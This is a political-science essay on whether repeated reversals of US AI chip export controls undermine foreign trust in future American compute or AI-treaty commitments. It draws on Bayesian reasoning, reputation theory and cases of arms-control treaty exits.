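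The number of people with a say in the decisions also fell. In 2023 Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and three other agencies and the White House refused, according to one of The Wire China's sources. In 2025 Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed his directorate, which had helped to design the controls. BIS lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and its remaining staff had no part in drafting the May 2025 software curbs. A former State Department official told the magazine that a few people in the White House and Commerce now made most decisions on AI policy.

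This suited Nvidia, whose lobbyists had achieved little under Biden. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024. Under Trump, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could take his case directly to the president. He argued that selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. In August 2025 Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts thought closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points. It's hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because the administration also had reason to offer China something in return for rare earths.

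By November 2026 the administration was openly divided over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Six sources told Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and again on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said on television that his department and three others had wanted Megaspeed on the list of restricted companies for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick in a White House meeting. The department had not added any companies to the list in more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in a second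 *Scoop*.

Ten days after Trump's third approval, BIS released the remote-access rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had both directed the work and written the text, in effect telling readers that another faction had won. A foreign government planning around US chip policy therefore has to estimate both which party will win the next election and which faction will prevail next.

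Some rules change because chips improve. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that deciding which chips to control was "a fraught process", and that officials had used the best information they had, but it kept changing. Even when a threshold stays the same, its effect changes over time. A chip that was among the best in the world in 2022 is middling four years later, so a fixed limit keeps buyers further and further behind the leading products.

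### Would more vetoes make promises more credible?

Many political scientists think a promise is more credible if more people would have to agree to break it. Lisa Martin developed this argument for international agreements in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). She argues that involving legislatures makes cooperation more reliable, although diplomats often see them as an obstacle because they can delay or reject a deal. A legislature that takes part in making a commitment reveals whether it is willing to carry it out, and the executive then finds it harder to abandon the commitment alone.

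A supply guarantee with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten. Suppose the only risk is that a president will want to break it. If Congress also had to consent, and refused half the time, the yearly risk would fall from 10 to 5 per cent and the chance of lasting ten years would rise to about 60 per cent (0.95^10). The gain would be smaller if Congress usually sided with the president, as it often does when one party controls both.

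US chip policy has few such safeguards. Other agencies blocked Commerce in 2023, but only because the president let them. Lutnick apparently had something close to a veto in 2026, but it depended on Trump's patience and protected a lack of enforcement. A foreign buyer could not have relied on either. Congress can question officials afterwards, which has some force. When Lutnick backed out of a Senate Banking Committee hearing planned for 10 December, its Republican chairman threatened to compel him, and a White House official said on 1 December that he would testify after all, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026).

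Getting Congress to back a commitment has become harder as the parties have moved apart. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that polarization makes it difficult to win bipartisan support for treaties and raises the risk of sharp policy swings when the presidency changes hands. Both effects make long-term promises to allies and adversaries less believable.

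Rachel Myrick tested whether foreigners see it that way in *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022). In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, she prompted some respondents to think about political polarization in the United States and compared their answers with those of respondents who received no prompt. The prompted group viewed the relationship between the two countries more negatively, was less willing to enter future partnerships with the United States, and was more sceptical of its global leadership. The prompt had less effect on their views on immediate security questions. The experiment is good evidence that polarization can damage a country's reputation even with a close ally. But it measured ordinary people's attitudes just after a prompt, and officials deciding whether to sign an agreement have more information and more at stake.

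Polarization helps explain why Trump dropped Biden's reporting order and Diffusion Rule, but not why he loosened controls on H20 and H200 sales to China. Both parties in Congress had supported strict controls, and people on his own side objected to the change.

### The case for easy change

A government that can change its rules quickly can also correct its mistakes quickly. Officials called the October 2023 controls, which stopped sales of A800s to Chinese companies, a "clean-up rule". A long public consultation would have given those companies months to stock up first. Foreign governments sometimes want a reversal, too. Morrison Foerster notes that American partners and allies had protested against the Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration abandoned it. If Congress had been able to block that decision, the rule's caps on some countries might have stayed in place.

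This is a strong argument for letting BIS adjust thresholds at short notice. It is a weaker defence of the H20 decisions, since the chip did not change between April and July 2025. Some of the mistakes also came from the same freedom that later let BIS correct them. Nvidia complained that the Biden administration had drafted the Diffusion Rule "in secret". With a comment period, India and Poland could have objected to the caps before BIS imposed them.

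## How much should a reversal lower another state's trust?

A reversal should lower trust a lot if a reliable government would have been unlikely to make it, and very little if almost any government would have done the same. A foreign ministry that receives an American promise about compute after watching Washington rewrite its chip rules doesn't know whether the US government changes course easily or only for good reasons. The rule changes are part of its evidence, and simple probability theory can help it decide how much weight to give them.

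### Steady and unsteady states

Suppose the observer thinks there are two types of state. In any given period, a steady state reverses its policy with probability *s*, and an unsteady state does so with a higher probability *u*. The observer starts with a belief about which type it faces, written as odds, so that a belief of 0.7 that the state is steady means odds of 7 to 3. It then watches for *n* periods and sees a reversal in *k* of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

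posterior odds = prior odds × (*s*/*u*)^*k* × ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *u*))^(*n* − *k*)

Each reversal multiplies the observer's odds that the state is steady by *s*/*u*, which is less than one, so the observer's confidence falls. Some of it returns with each period without a reversal, which multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *u*), a factor greater than one.

In an example with invented numbers, the observer initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to the state being steady. It thinks a steady state reverses policy in 10 per cent of periods and an unsteady one in 40 per cent, and it sees three reversals in six periods. Each reversal divides the odds that the state is steady by four, and each period without a reversal multiplies them by 1.5. The odds fall from 7/3 to about 0.12, a probability of about 0.11.

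The observer's estimate of the chance of a reversal in the next period also rises, from 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19 to 0.11 × 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.4, or about 0.37. Whether 0.37 is too high depends on how much the observer would lose if the promise failed. Trust also returns slowly in this example, since the state would need eight quiet periods in a row to bring the belief back up to 0.7.

Now suppose that even steady states often have good reasons to change a rule, because chips improve and buyers find loopholes. The observer sets *s* at 0.3 and leaves everything else the same. After the same three reversals, the observer's belief that the state is steady falls only to 0.61.

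| | Steady states rarely reverse (*s* = 0.1) | Steady states often reverse (*s* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the state is steady, before | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Belief that the state is steady, after | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Chance of a reversal next period, before | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a reversal next period, after | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Chance of no reversal in the next ten periods, after | 0.04 | 0.02 |

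In the right-hand column, the state keeps most of its reputation, but the chance of another reversal is still 0.34, almost as high as in the left-hand column. An excuse therefore protects a state's reputation without making its policy predictable. For example, a Malaysian data centre operator could accept that the US government had a sound reason for every rule change since 2024 and still refuse to sign a ten-year contract that depends on the current rule.

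The bottom row is more surprising, because after the same record, the state with the better reputation is less likely to go ten periods without a reversal. Only a state that reverses 10 per cent of the time has much chance of lasting that long, and the observer in the right-hand column doesn't believe such states exist.

### Which reversals count, and for what?

These results depend heavily on what the observer counts. The US record contains seven reversals, but ten, five or one under other definitions. The formula also treats each period as independent, although a single cause can produce several reversals. If the observer in the left-hand column decides that all three reversals came from one change of president and counts them as one, its belief that the state is steady rises from 0.70 to 0.82, and it puts the chance of another reversal at only 0.16. But American presidential elections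 come every four years, so this observer should still worry about a promise that has to last ten years.

The reason for a reversal also matters. Four of the seven US reversals were part of a bargain. If a steady government would have been nearly as likely as an unsteady one to accept a particular bargain, *s*/*u* is close to one and the observer learns almost nothing from the reversal. The withdrawal of Samsung's and SK Hynix's authorisations was not part of a bargain, so it should lower trust more.

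The formula also predicts only the next reversal of the same kind. An observer who uses it to judge an AI treaty assumes that a government treats treaties and licensing rules alike. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the chip record is irrelevant, so the observer should keep its original estimate of 0.19. The chance that the state breaks the treaty in a given period is then 0.37*q* + 0.19(1 − *q*). This is about 0.23 if *q* is a quarter and about 0.28 if *q* is a half.

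Scholars of international relations disagree about how much a state's past conduct reveals, and most of their disagreements bear on either *s*/*u* or *q*.

### Breaches that everybody expected

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that states comply with treaties partly because a good reputation makes their promises more credible, so they can ask for more in return. Other states expect a government with a good reputation to keep its word even when that requires a fairly large sacrifice, and a government with a bad reputation to keep it only when the sacrifice is small. They therefore learn most when the sacrifice lies between those two limits, and nothing when it lies outside them, where *s* equals *u*. Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a country in the middle of a civil war loses no reputation when it neglects an environmental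 treaty, since nobody expected it to comply.

Guzman's theory concerns legal obligations, and the chip-rule changes broke none. But his point about expectations still helps to sort those changes. Few foreign governments can have been surprised when Trump revoked one of Biden's executive orders on his first day back in office. Many governments would also have traded away some export curbs to get rare earths. The H200 decision and the loss of the South Korean authorisations were harder to predict.

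Guzman claims only that reputation has some effect at the margin, and that stronger interests can outweigh it. Brewster, another legal scholar, is more sceptical. She sees why the idea appeals to scholars, since it lets them assume that states are selfish and still expect them to mostly obey international law.

The best evidence that reputation matters comes from government debt. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) studied three centuries of lending to governments and found that a government's standing with investors rises or falls when it acts against their expectations. He found surprisingly little evidence that creditors made governments repay by threatening them with force, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing to refuse them future loans. But an investor judging a new bond can look at how the same government treated the last one. The nearest equivalent for chips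 would be judging next year's licensing rule by this year's, and a treaty is a different kind of promise from a licensing rule.

Fourakis (2022) provides closer evidence on whether a government's policies affect trust in its promises. He used IMF forecasts and the prices of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a government's failure to repay. When a government ran an unexpectedly large budget deficit, investors thought it more likely to default in future, even after he accounted for the extra debt. They drew this conclusion even though a deficit breaks no contract with bondholders, just as a new chip rule breaks no contract with a foreign buyer. However, deficits and defaults both concern a government's finances, while a licensing rule has less in common with a treaty.

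*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders' domestic choices can earn them an international reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to stand firm. If so, a foreign government might learn something about Trump even from the reporting order, which applied only to American developers.

### One reputation or several?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, deny that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word. They compare a state to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches your website. If he has just moved in next door, you may decide he is untrustworthy and cancel your plan to have him look after your house. If he has done odd jobs for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks.

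In one theory of reputation, the cost of keeping an agreement varies, and a state breaks the agreement when the cost exceeds the benefit. A breach is therefore informative only about other agreements that are exposed to the same kinds of shock and that the state values no more than the one it broke. The theory's example is American payments to international organizations. UN officials knew that the United States was behind on its UN dues, while NATO officials knew that it paid its NATO bills, and neither group cared about its overall payment record.

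This suggests that *q* should differ between compute commitments. Chip rules have changed because of trade bargaining with China, lobbying by Nvidia, disputes between departments and improvements in the chips themselves. A promise to supply chips to an ally would face all of these pressures. A mutual cap on training runs would face some of them, plus others that chip rules never have, such as the fear that a rival is secretly pulling ahead. These pressures would hardly affect an agreement to notify each other of AI accidents. A foreign government should therefore give the chip record the most weight when judging a promise to supply chips.

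The loss of trust should also depend on how much the United States values the agreement. Washington would presumably value a treaty that restrained China's most dangerous AI projects more than a licensing threshold for the H20, so its willingness to trade away the threshold is weak evidence that it would abandon the treaty. Downs and Jones use the same reasoning to explain why Germany needed no reassurance about American protection after US troops turned back from landing in Haiti.

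Small states have more reason to worry about a reversal that affects someone else. Downs and Jones argue that these states can learn the most from how their partner treats others, because the partner probably values those other relationships at least as much. If the US government can withdraw a permission from the largest chipmakers in South Korea, a useful ally, Malaysia should expect no better treatment. China can learn less from the same event, because its goodwill matters to Washington for other reasons.

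To apply the theory, observers have to estimate how much another government values each agreement and what might make it more burdensome. Downs and Jones concede that real governments may not make such fine distinctions. They also make an exception for new states and for governments that break sharply with the past, which have a single reputation until they build up separate ones. Similarly, no state has a record of keeping or breaking an AI treaty, so observers have to rely on related evidence. The closest record on compute is the chip rules, and the closest on treaties is past withdrawals from arms control agreements.

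Having a separate reputation in each policy area may give a government more reason to be careful. Guzman points out that if a country's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade decision matters more. Similarly, if other states judged US compute promises only by US compute policy, a US government that wanted an AI agreement would have a strong reason to keep its chip rules stable.

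### Looking at power and interests instead

Some scholars doubt that governments pay much attention to past conduct. Press, in *What causes credibility?* (2001), used American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, but American and British leaders took its threats increasingly seriously. Press would expect this from the balance of power and interests, whereas if past behaviour mattered, the threats should have lost credibility. Yet the same leaders worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

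Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found much the same in German decision-making before the Second World War. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it favoured Germany. They did not judge the threats by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments.

If Chinese officials think this way, *q* is close to zero. They would ask what the United States stood to gain by leaving a compute treaty five years from now and what China could do about it, and they would give little weight to the history of the H20.

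There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Press studied threats in military crises, which test whether a state will accept a fight, but a promise of supply or restraint tests whether it will give up a gain. Archives can also hide the influence of past actions. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, note that officials seldom write down what everyone in the room takes for granted, and that past actions matter partly because they shape beliefs about a state's interests. For example, a Chinese official who watched Washington sell H200s for a 25 per cent cut might conclude that it cares more about revenue than about denying China compute. A memo he wrote years later might mention only America's commercial interests, even though he had inferred them from a reversal.

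Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, identify another bias. Governments tend to avoid actions that would badly damage their reputations, so historians mostly observe actions that did little damage. By the same reasoning, the Trump administration may have reversed the chip rules partly because it expected other governments not to mind much.

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argues that people attribute others' unwelcome behaviour to bad character but their welcome behaviour to circumstances, according to a summary by NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry. An ally that the United States abandons will think the Americans are weak, but an ally they protect may think it was simply worth protecting.

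On this theory, the chip reversals can harm the US reputation in Beijing but hardly improve it. Four of the seven reversals loosened restrictions on China, and Chinese officials would credit those to their own control over rare earths or to Nvidia's need for sales. They would blame the next tightening on American hostility. Other governments would welcome and resent different reversals. The end of the Diffusion Rule was good news for Poland, so Polish officials might attribute it to pressure from allies, while South Koreans would hold the lost authorisations against the US.

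### Trump's reputation or America's?

A government that takes the record seriously still has to decide whether to blame Trump or the United States for it. If it blames Trump, the record should matter less after his term ends in January 2029, but his successor will inherit the distrust if it blames the country.

McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, argue that states can strengthen cooperation by blaming the leader rather than the state. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

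Their model uses the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each state gains by betraying a cooperative partner but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. A state gets *T* = 4 from betraying a cooperative partner, *R* = 3 from mutual cooperation and *P* = 2 when both refuse to cooperate. Suppose the partner would never cooperate again after a single betrayal. A state then does at least as well by cooperating if it values the next period's payoff at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 1/2 as much as today's.

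If the partner withholds cooperation only while the guilty leader is in office, citizens can restore it by replacing that leader, so a leader who wants to stay in power has more to lose. If *V* is the value of holding office for one period, the required fraction becomes (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R* + *V*). With an invented *V* of 3, the fraction is only a quarter, so even a fairly impatient leader would cooperate. This works only if citizens can replace the leader easily, which is why McGillivray and Smith expect democracies to be more trustworthy.

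Trump fits this model poorly because the Constitution bars him from a third term. Voters can't threaten to remove him at the next election, and few would base their vote on another country's chip supply anyway. But the clean slate may still matter, because a foreign government that blames Trump personally has a reason to wait for his successor before signing anything. It also has less reason to spend billions on permanently replacing American suppliers. The disadvantage is that trust in a reliable president would also end with his term, and an agreement meant to last twenty years has to survive several presidents, including some whom nobody can yet judge.

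Renshon and colleagues tested how people divide blame for backing down between a country and its leader. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans online and described a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, A and B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader or a previous one had been in charge then, and whether its leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. They also varied the military balance. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down in the new dispute.

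Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80 per cent if it had stood firm before, and at 35 per cent if it had backed down. The effect of past behaviour was smaller, but still large, when A had changed leaders. Among participants who read that the leader had complete control, a record of standing firm raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a different one had taken over.

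The leader's influence also mattered. Having the same leader added 16 points to the effect when the leader had little control and 24 points when the leader had complete control. A second experiment in February 2015 used a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. The pattern held but personal reputation mattered less, adding 5 points when the leader had little control and 11 points when the leader had complete control.

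Because so few people now decide US chip policy, foreign governments should attribute more of the record to Trump personally than they would if Congress had voted for each change. But even when the leader in the experiment had complete control, more than half of the effect (28 of 51 points) remained after a change of leader. The next president would probably inherit part of Trump's record on chips, whatever their own views.

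I would not carry these numbers over to a treaty, though, and neither should a foreign ministry.

The participants were members of the American public reading about a hypothetical crisis, and Renshon and colleagues care more about the direction of the effects than their size. They also measured resolve, which differs from reliability. A president who reimposed chip controls despite Chinese retaliation might look both more resolute and less reliable.

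### Three reasons to hedge

Some governments will respond to the chip record by hedging, which means protecting themselves against the loss of American supply or cooperation. They might develop their own chips, find a second supplier, build up a stockpile or stay out of an agreement. It would be easy to take all of this as proof that the reversals have destroyed trust, but a state could hedge for at least three reasons:

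- It dislikes the current rule because the rule is strict.
- It fears the other state's power over it, whatever the rule says today.
- It doubts that the other state will keep its future promises.

Only the last of these is a loss of credibility, and the reversals may not have caused it. A buyer could doubt a supply guarantee simply because it sees that the supplier will be tempted to break it.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about when a state will hedge more or less.

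| What changes | If it dislikes the rule | If it fears the other's power | If it doubts future promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule loosens, but the supplier can tighten it again at will | Hedges less | Little change | Little change |
| The rule stays strict, but the supplier accepts a heavy penalty for changing it | Little change | Little change | Hedges less |
| The rule swings back and forth around the same average strictness | Little change | Little change | Hedges more |
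| The supplier's technical lead shrinks and its rules stay the same | Little change | Hedges less | Little change |

Loosening a rule is a particularly useful test because a state that merely disliked the strict version should welcome the change. The United States has loosened its rules for China several times, so researchers can check whether Chinese buyers came back and whether their government encouraged them to. If China kept hedging, dislike of the rule can't be the whole explanation, but fear and doubt would both remain possible.

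A choice between two contracts could help to distinguish a buyer's distrust of the supplier's promise from its fear of dependence. Suppose a supplier offers either 100,000 chips under a licence that it can revoke, or 70,000 chips with a large deposit that the buyer keeps if delivery fails. Assume that the deposit makes delivery certain, that a revoked licence means no chips at all, and that the buyer cares only about the expected number of chips. The buyer should choose the smaller contract if it thinks the licence has less than a 70 per cent chance of surviving. A buyer that takes the 70,000 chips and stops looking for alternatives was worried about the promise, while one that takes them and keeps building its own chip industry at full speed is more likely to fear dependence itself.

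Fear and doubt overlap, however, since a buyer that trusted a supplier completely would have little reason to fear its control over chips. The timing of a state's hedging can help separate them. If the state began hedging long before the reversals and continued at the same pace afterwards, the reversals probably had little effect on its trust. If it hedged more after each reversal, including those that helped it, and the balance of power had not changed, the reversals probably lowered its trust.

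Public statements are weaker evidence than records of private deliberations, like those Press used, because a government that wants looser rules has a reason to call the United States unreliable whether or not it believes this. But governments usually keep such records secret for decades.

Researchers also have to distinguish distrust from punishment. Downs and Jones suggest looking at where a state cuts cooperation. A state that expects another betrayal withdraws where a betrayal would hurt it most, whereas a state that wants to punish or coerce its partner withdraws where the partner will suffer most. By that test, restricting sales of rare earths to American manufacturers looks like coercion, and replacing American chips in a country's own power grid or army looks like distrust.

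## What happened after states left arms control and security agreements?

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) uses treaty records going back to 1945 and finds that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members join slightly fewer treaties with it over the following years, while other countries join about as many as before. Reactions in nuclear arms control have been less consistent. Russia signed a new treaty with the United States within six months of hearing that Washington would leave an old one, but Iran spent more than a year asking for a guarantee that no American president could give.

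### The treaties that members did not join

Schmidt examined 2,579 treaties with three or more parties from the United Nations' public treaty register and found 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state withdrew while others remained. He focused on the 222 cases in which the state was the first to leave, because one departure can prompt others and members may expect the later ones.

For each exit, Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states that had never joined the treaty. He matched the two groups on trade and past cooperation with the leaving state, power, level of democracy and a few other traits. He then counted, among the treaties the leaving state already belonged to, how many each state ratified per year. The estimated effect is the change among members minus the change among non-members, which removes any trend that both groups share. In his illustration, the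 members' average falls from 1.5 treaties to 0.5 and the non-members' from 1 to 0.5, so the effect of the exit is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, or half a treaty fewer per member.

In the real data, members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the leaving state over the seven years after the exit. The gap was widest in the fourth year, at 9.8 per cent. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together would normally ratify 368 treaties with the leaving state in seven years, but ratify about 339 after an exit.

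Schmidt used the timing to test two other explanations. If exits were only a symptom of changing interests or power, members should have begun to pull back before the announcement, but they generally didn't. If an exit damaged a state's reputation in general, non-members should have reacted too, since withdrawals are public, but they didn't. Schmidt concludes that governments learn mostly from promises made to them. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran's president said it had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be "discouraging" if the deal became hard to continue.

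After a state left an economic or security treaty, the other members also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with it, though this effect was smaller when Schmidt excluded treaties that fell into both categories. The effect of withdrawal was about the same whether or not the state had since changed its leader, which suggests that the next American president may not start with a clean record. France was an exception. Its allies joined fewer treaties with it after Charles de Gaulle took it out of a NATO agreement on stationing troops in 1966, but the number was back to normal by 1972, two years after his death.

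If chip rules work the same way, the reversals should have damaged US credibility most with governments that had relied on US assurances. South Korea is the clearest example, because Samsung and SK Hynix lost permissions the US had granted them. Malaysia is a less clear case, because it suffered material losses but Washington had promised it nothing, and in Schmidt's theory both losses and broken commitments matter.

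The study is a weak guide to arms control. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt left out treaties between two states because the register rarely shows which of them ended the treaty, and the register doesn't include states that quietly stopped complying. His count also gives a fisheries convention the same weight as a missile treaty. We can't infer from the 7.9 per cent drop in ratifications whether China would sign a cap on training runs.

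### Leaving international organizations

Research on international organizations finds some damage to reputations but little material harm. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds that about half of the states that left came back. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and rejoined it twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Most exits don't lead to others, although other states can follow when a powerful one leaves. Eight countries left the UN's industrial development agency in the years after Britain did in 2012.

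*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), by the same two political scientists, examines how leaving affects the state that leaves. Investors rated states that had left as riskier, and other governments were less likely to elect them to the UN Security Council. The whole General Assembly votes in those elections, so this result is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's finding that outsiders don't react. The material losses were limited, partly because states tend to leave when they have little to lose, which is the kind of bias that Wu and Wolford describe.

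Arias finds in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that global public support for an agreement remains largely intact after the United States leaves it.

A high number of exits is also weak evidence that a state is unreliable, because countries that cooperate a lot also leave many treaties they no longer need. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts over 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and finds that the states most prone to leaving include Canada and Sweden, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined.

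### Five nuclear agreements

None of the best-known nuclear cases is in Schmidt's data, because they involved only two states, came after 2010 or were never treaties. They also ended in legally different ways. A state exits lawfully if it gives the notice that a treaty requires. It commits a breach if it stops complying while the treaty still binds it. A government can also abandon an informal arrangement, which is a political promise and not a treaty. Doing so may be legal under its own domestic law but still look like betrayal to the other side.

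| Agreement | Form | How it ended | Next nuclear agreement between the main parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | Lawful US exit, 2002 | Moscow Treaty, May 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Informal, endorsed by the UN Security Council | US reversal, 2018 | Interim memorandum, June 2026 |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Informal | Collapse in 2002–03, with each side blaming the other | Joint statement, September 2005 |
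| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Russian breach, then lawful US exit in 2019 | Extension of New START, February 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Russian suspension in 2023, expiry in 2026 | None by December 2026 |

### The exit that Russia shrugged off

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could hope to strike first and then block the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush wanted a wider defence against states such as North Korea, and in December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice to withdraw. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

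The US decision to leave the ABM Treaty did not destroy later cooperation with Russia, even though many American and Russian experts regarded the treaty as the foundation of nuclear arms control. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each side to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. New START followed in 2010, with lower limits and on-site inspections, and in 2021 the two governments extended it for five years without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts.

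Russia had little reason for alarm when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It had thousands of warheads, far more than any planned American defence could stop, so it would have years to respond if the defence improved. It also wanted reductions because it was struggling to pay for its existing arsenal. Both countries still wanted smaller arsenals after the treaty ended, which is roughly what one would expect from Press's work on power and interests.

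But the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament had tied START II to the survival of the ABM Treaty. Russia kept signing agreements, but it also hedged against another American reversal. When it signed New START, it declared that it might leave if American missile defences grew too much. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear delivery systems and described them as an answer to the US withdrawal. No treaty limits missile defences today.

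### Iran asks for a guarantee

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept close inspection, keep only a small stockpile of enriched uranium and enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The Obama administration did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty and described it to Congress as a set of political commitments.

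President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. For a year Iran mostly stayed within them while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. Then it broke the limits one at a time, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

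When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again. American negotiators replied that Biden could not bind his successors to a political commitment. This is the best evidence in the five cases that a reversal lowered the value of a later promise. Iran wanted longer-lasting sanctions relief, not more of it, because companies would not invest in a country that might be under sanctions again in three years. Iran's position was like that of the buyer in the chip example, who has to decide whether to build its data centres.

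Distrust was only part of the reason the talks failed in 2022. The two sides also disagreed over the US listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization and over an unfinished investigation into old traces of uranium. Iran had a more hardline president by then. Its engineers had also spent three years learning to run better centrifuges, so the old limits would have given the United States less time than before to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. The American exit would have made the deal harder to revive even if Iran had trusted Biden.

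Iran's situation is now much worse. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. On 17 June 2026 Trump signed an interim agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that, according to American officials, the text waived sanctions but did not permanently end them. The two countries left the wider nuclear programme for two months of further talks, which was very little time for such an old dispute, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026). By November they had settled into "a frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz,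 according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

Iran signed another deal with the United States even after the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal and the two countries had fought a war. Iran was under great pressure, and the new terms required less trust than those of 2015 because Iran could start selling oil at once, each side could stop complying if the other did, and neither had to rely on a promise lasting fifteen years.

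### North Korea and the unfinished reactors

The Agreed Framework of 1994 shows how hard it can be to say which side reversed its policy. Under the agreement, which like the Iran deal was not a treaty, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle the reactor and plant at Yongbyon that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, to deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime, and to move towards normal relations.

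Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks later, and many of them disliked the arrangement. Fuel oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Inspectors confirmed throughout that the plutonium freeze was holding. But North Korea had also been secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and the Bush administration confronted it about this in October 2002. The oil shipments then stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

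North Korea and the United States could each point to a promise the other had broken. North Korea cheated by enriching uranium, while the United States was slow to deliver what it had promised, and no inspectors were there to record the delays. A compute agreement that traded chips for inspections could go wrong in the same way if licensing officials were slow to approve the chips.

Diplomacy continued after the 1994 agreement collapsed. North Korea promised in September 2005 to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 2008 it blew up the cooling tower of its reactor in front of television cameras. But the later deals proceeded in small steps, with each side waiting for the other to move, and all of them broke down. By 2017 North Korea had tested six nuclear devices, and in 2022 it passed a law declaring its status as a nuclear power irreversible. The collapse of the 1994 agreement probably made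 both sides more cautious, though it's hard to separate that effect from North Korea's growing wish to keep the bomb.

### When the other side has already cheated

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. After several years of fruitless meetings, the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty in August, with public support from its NATO allies.

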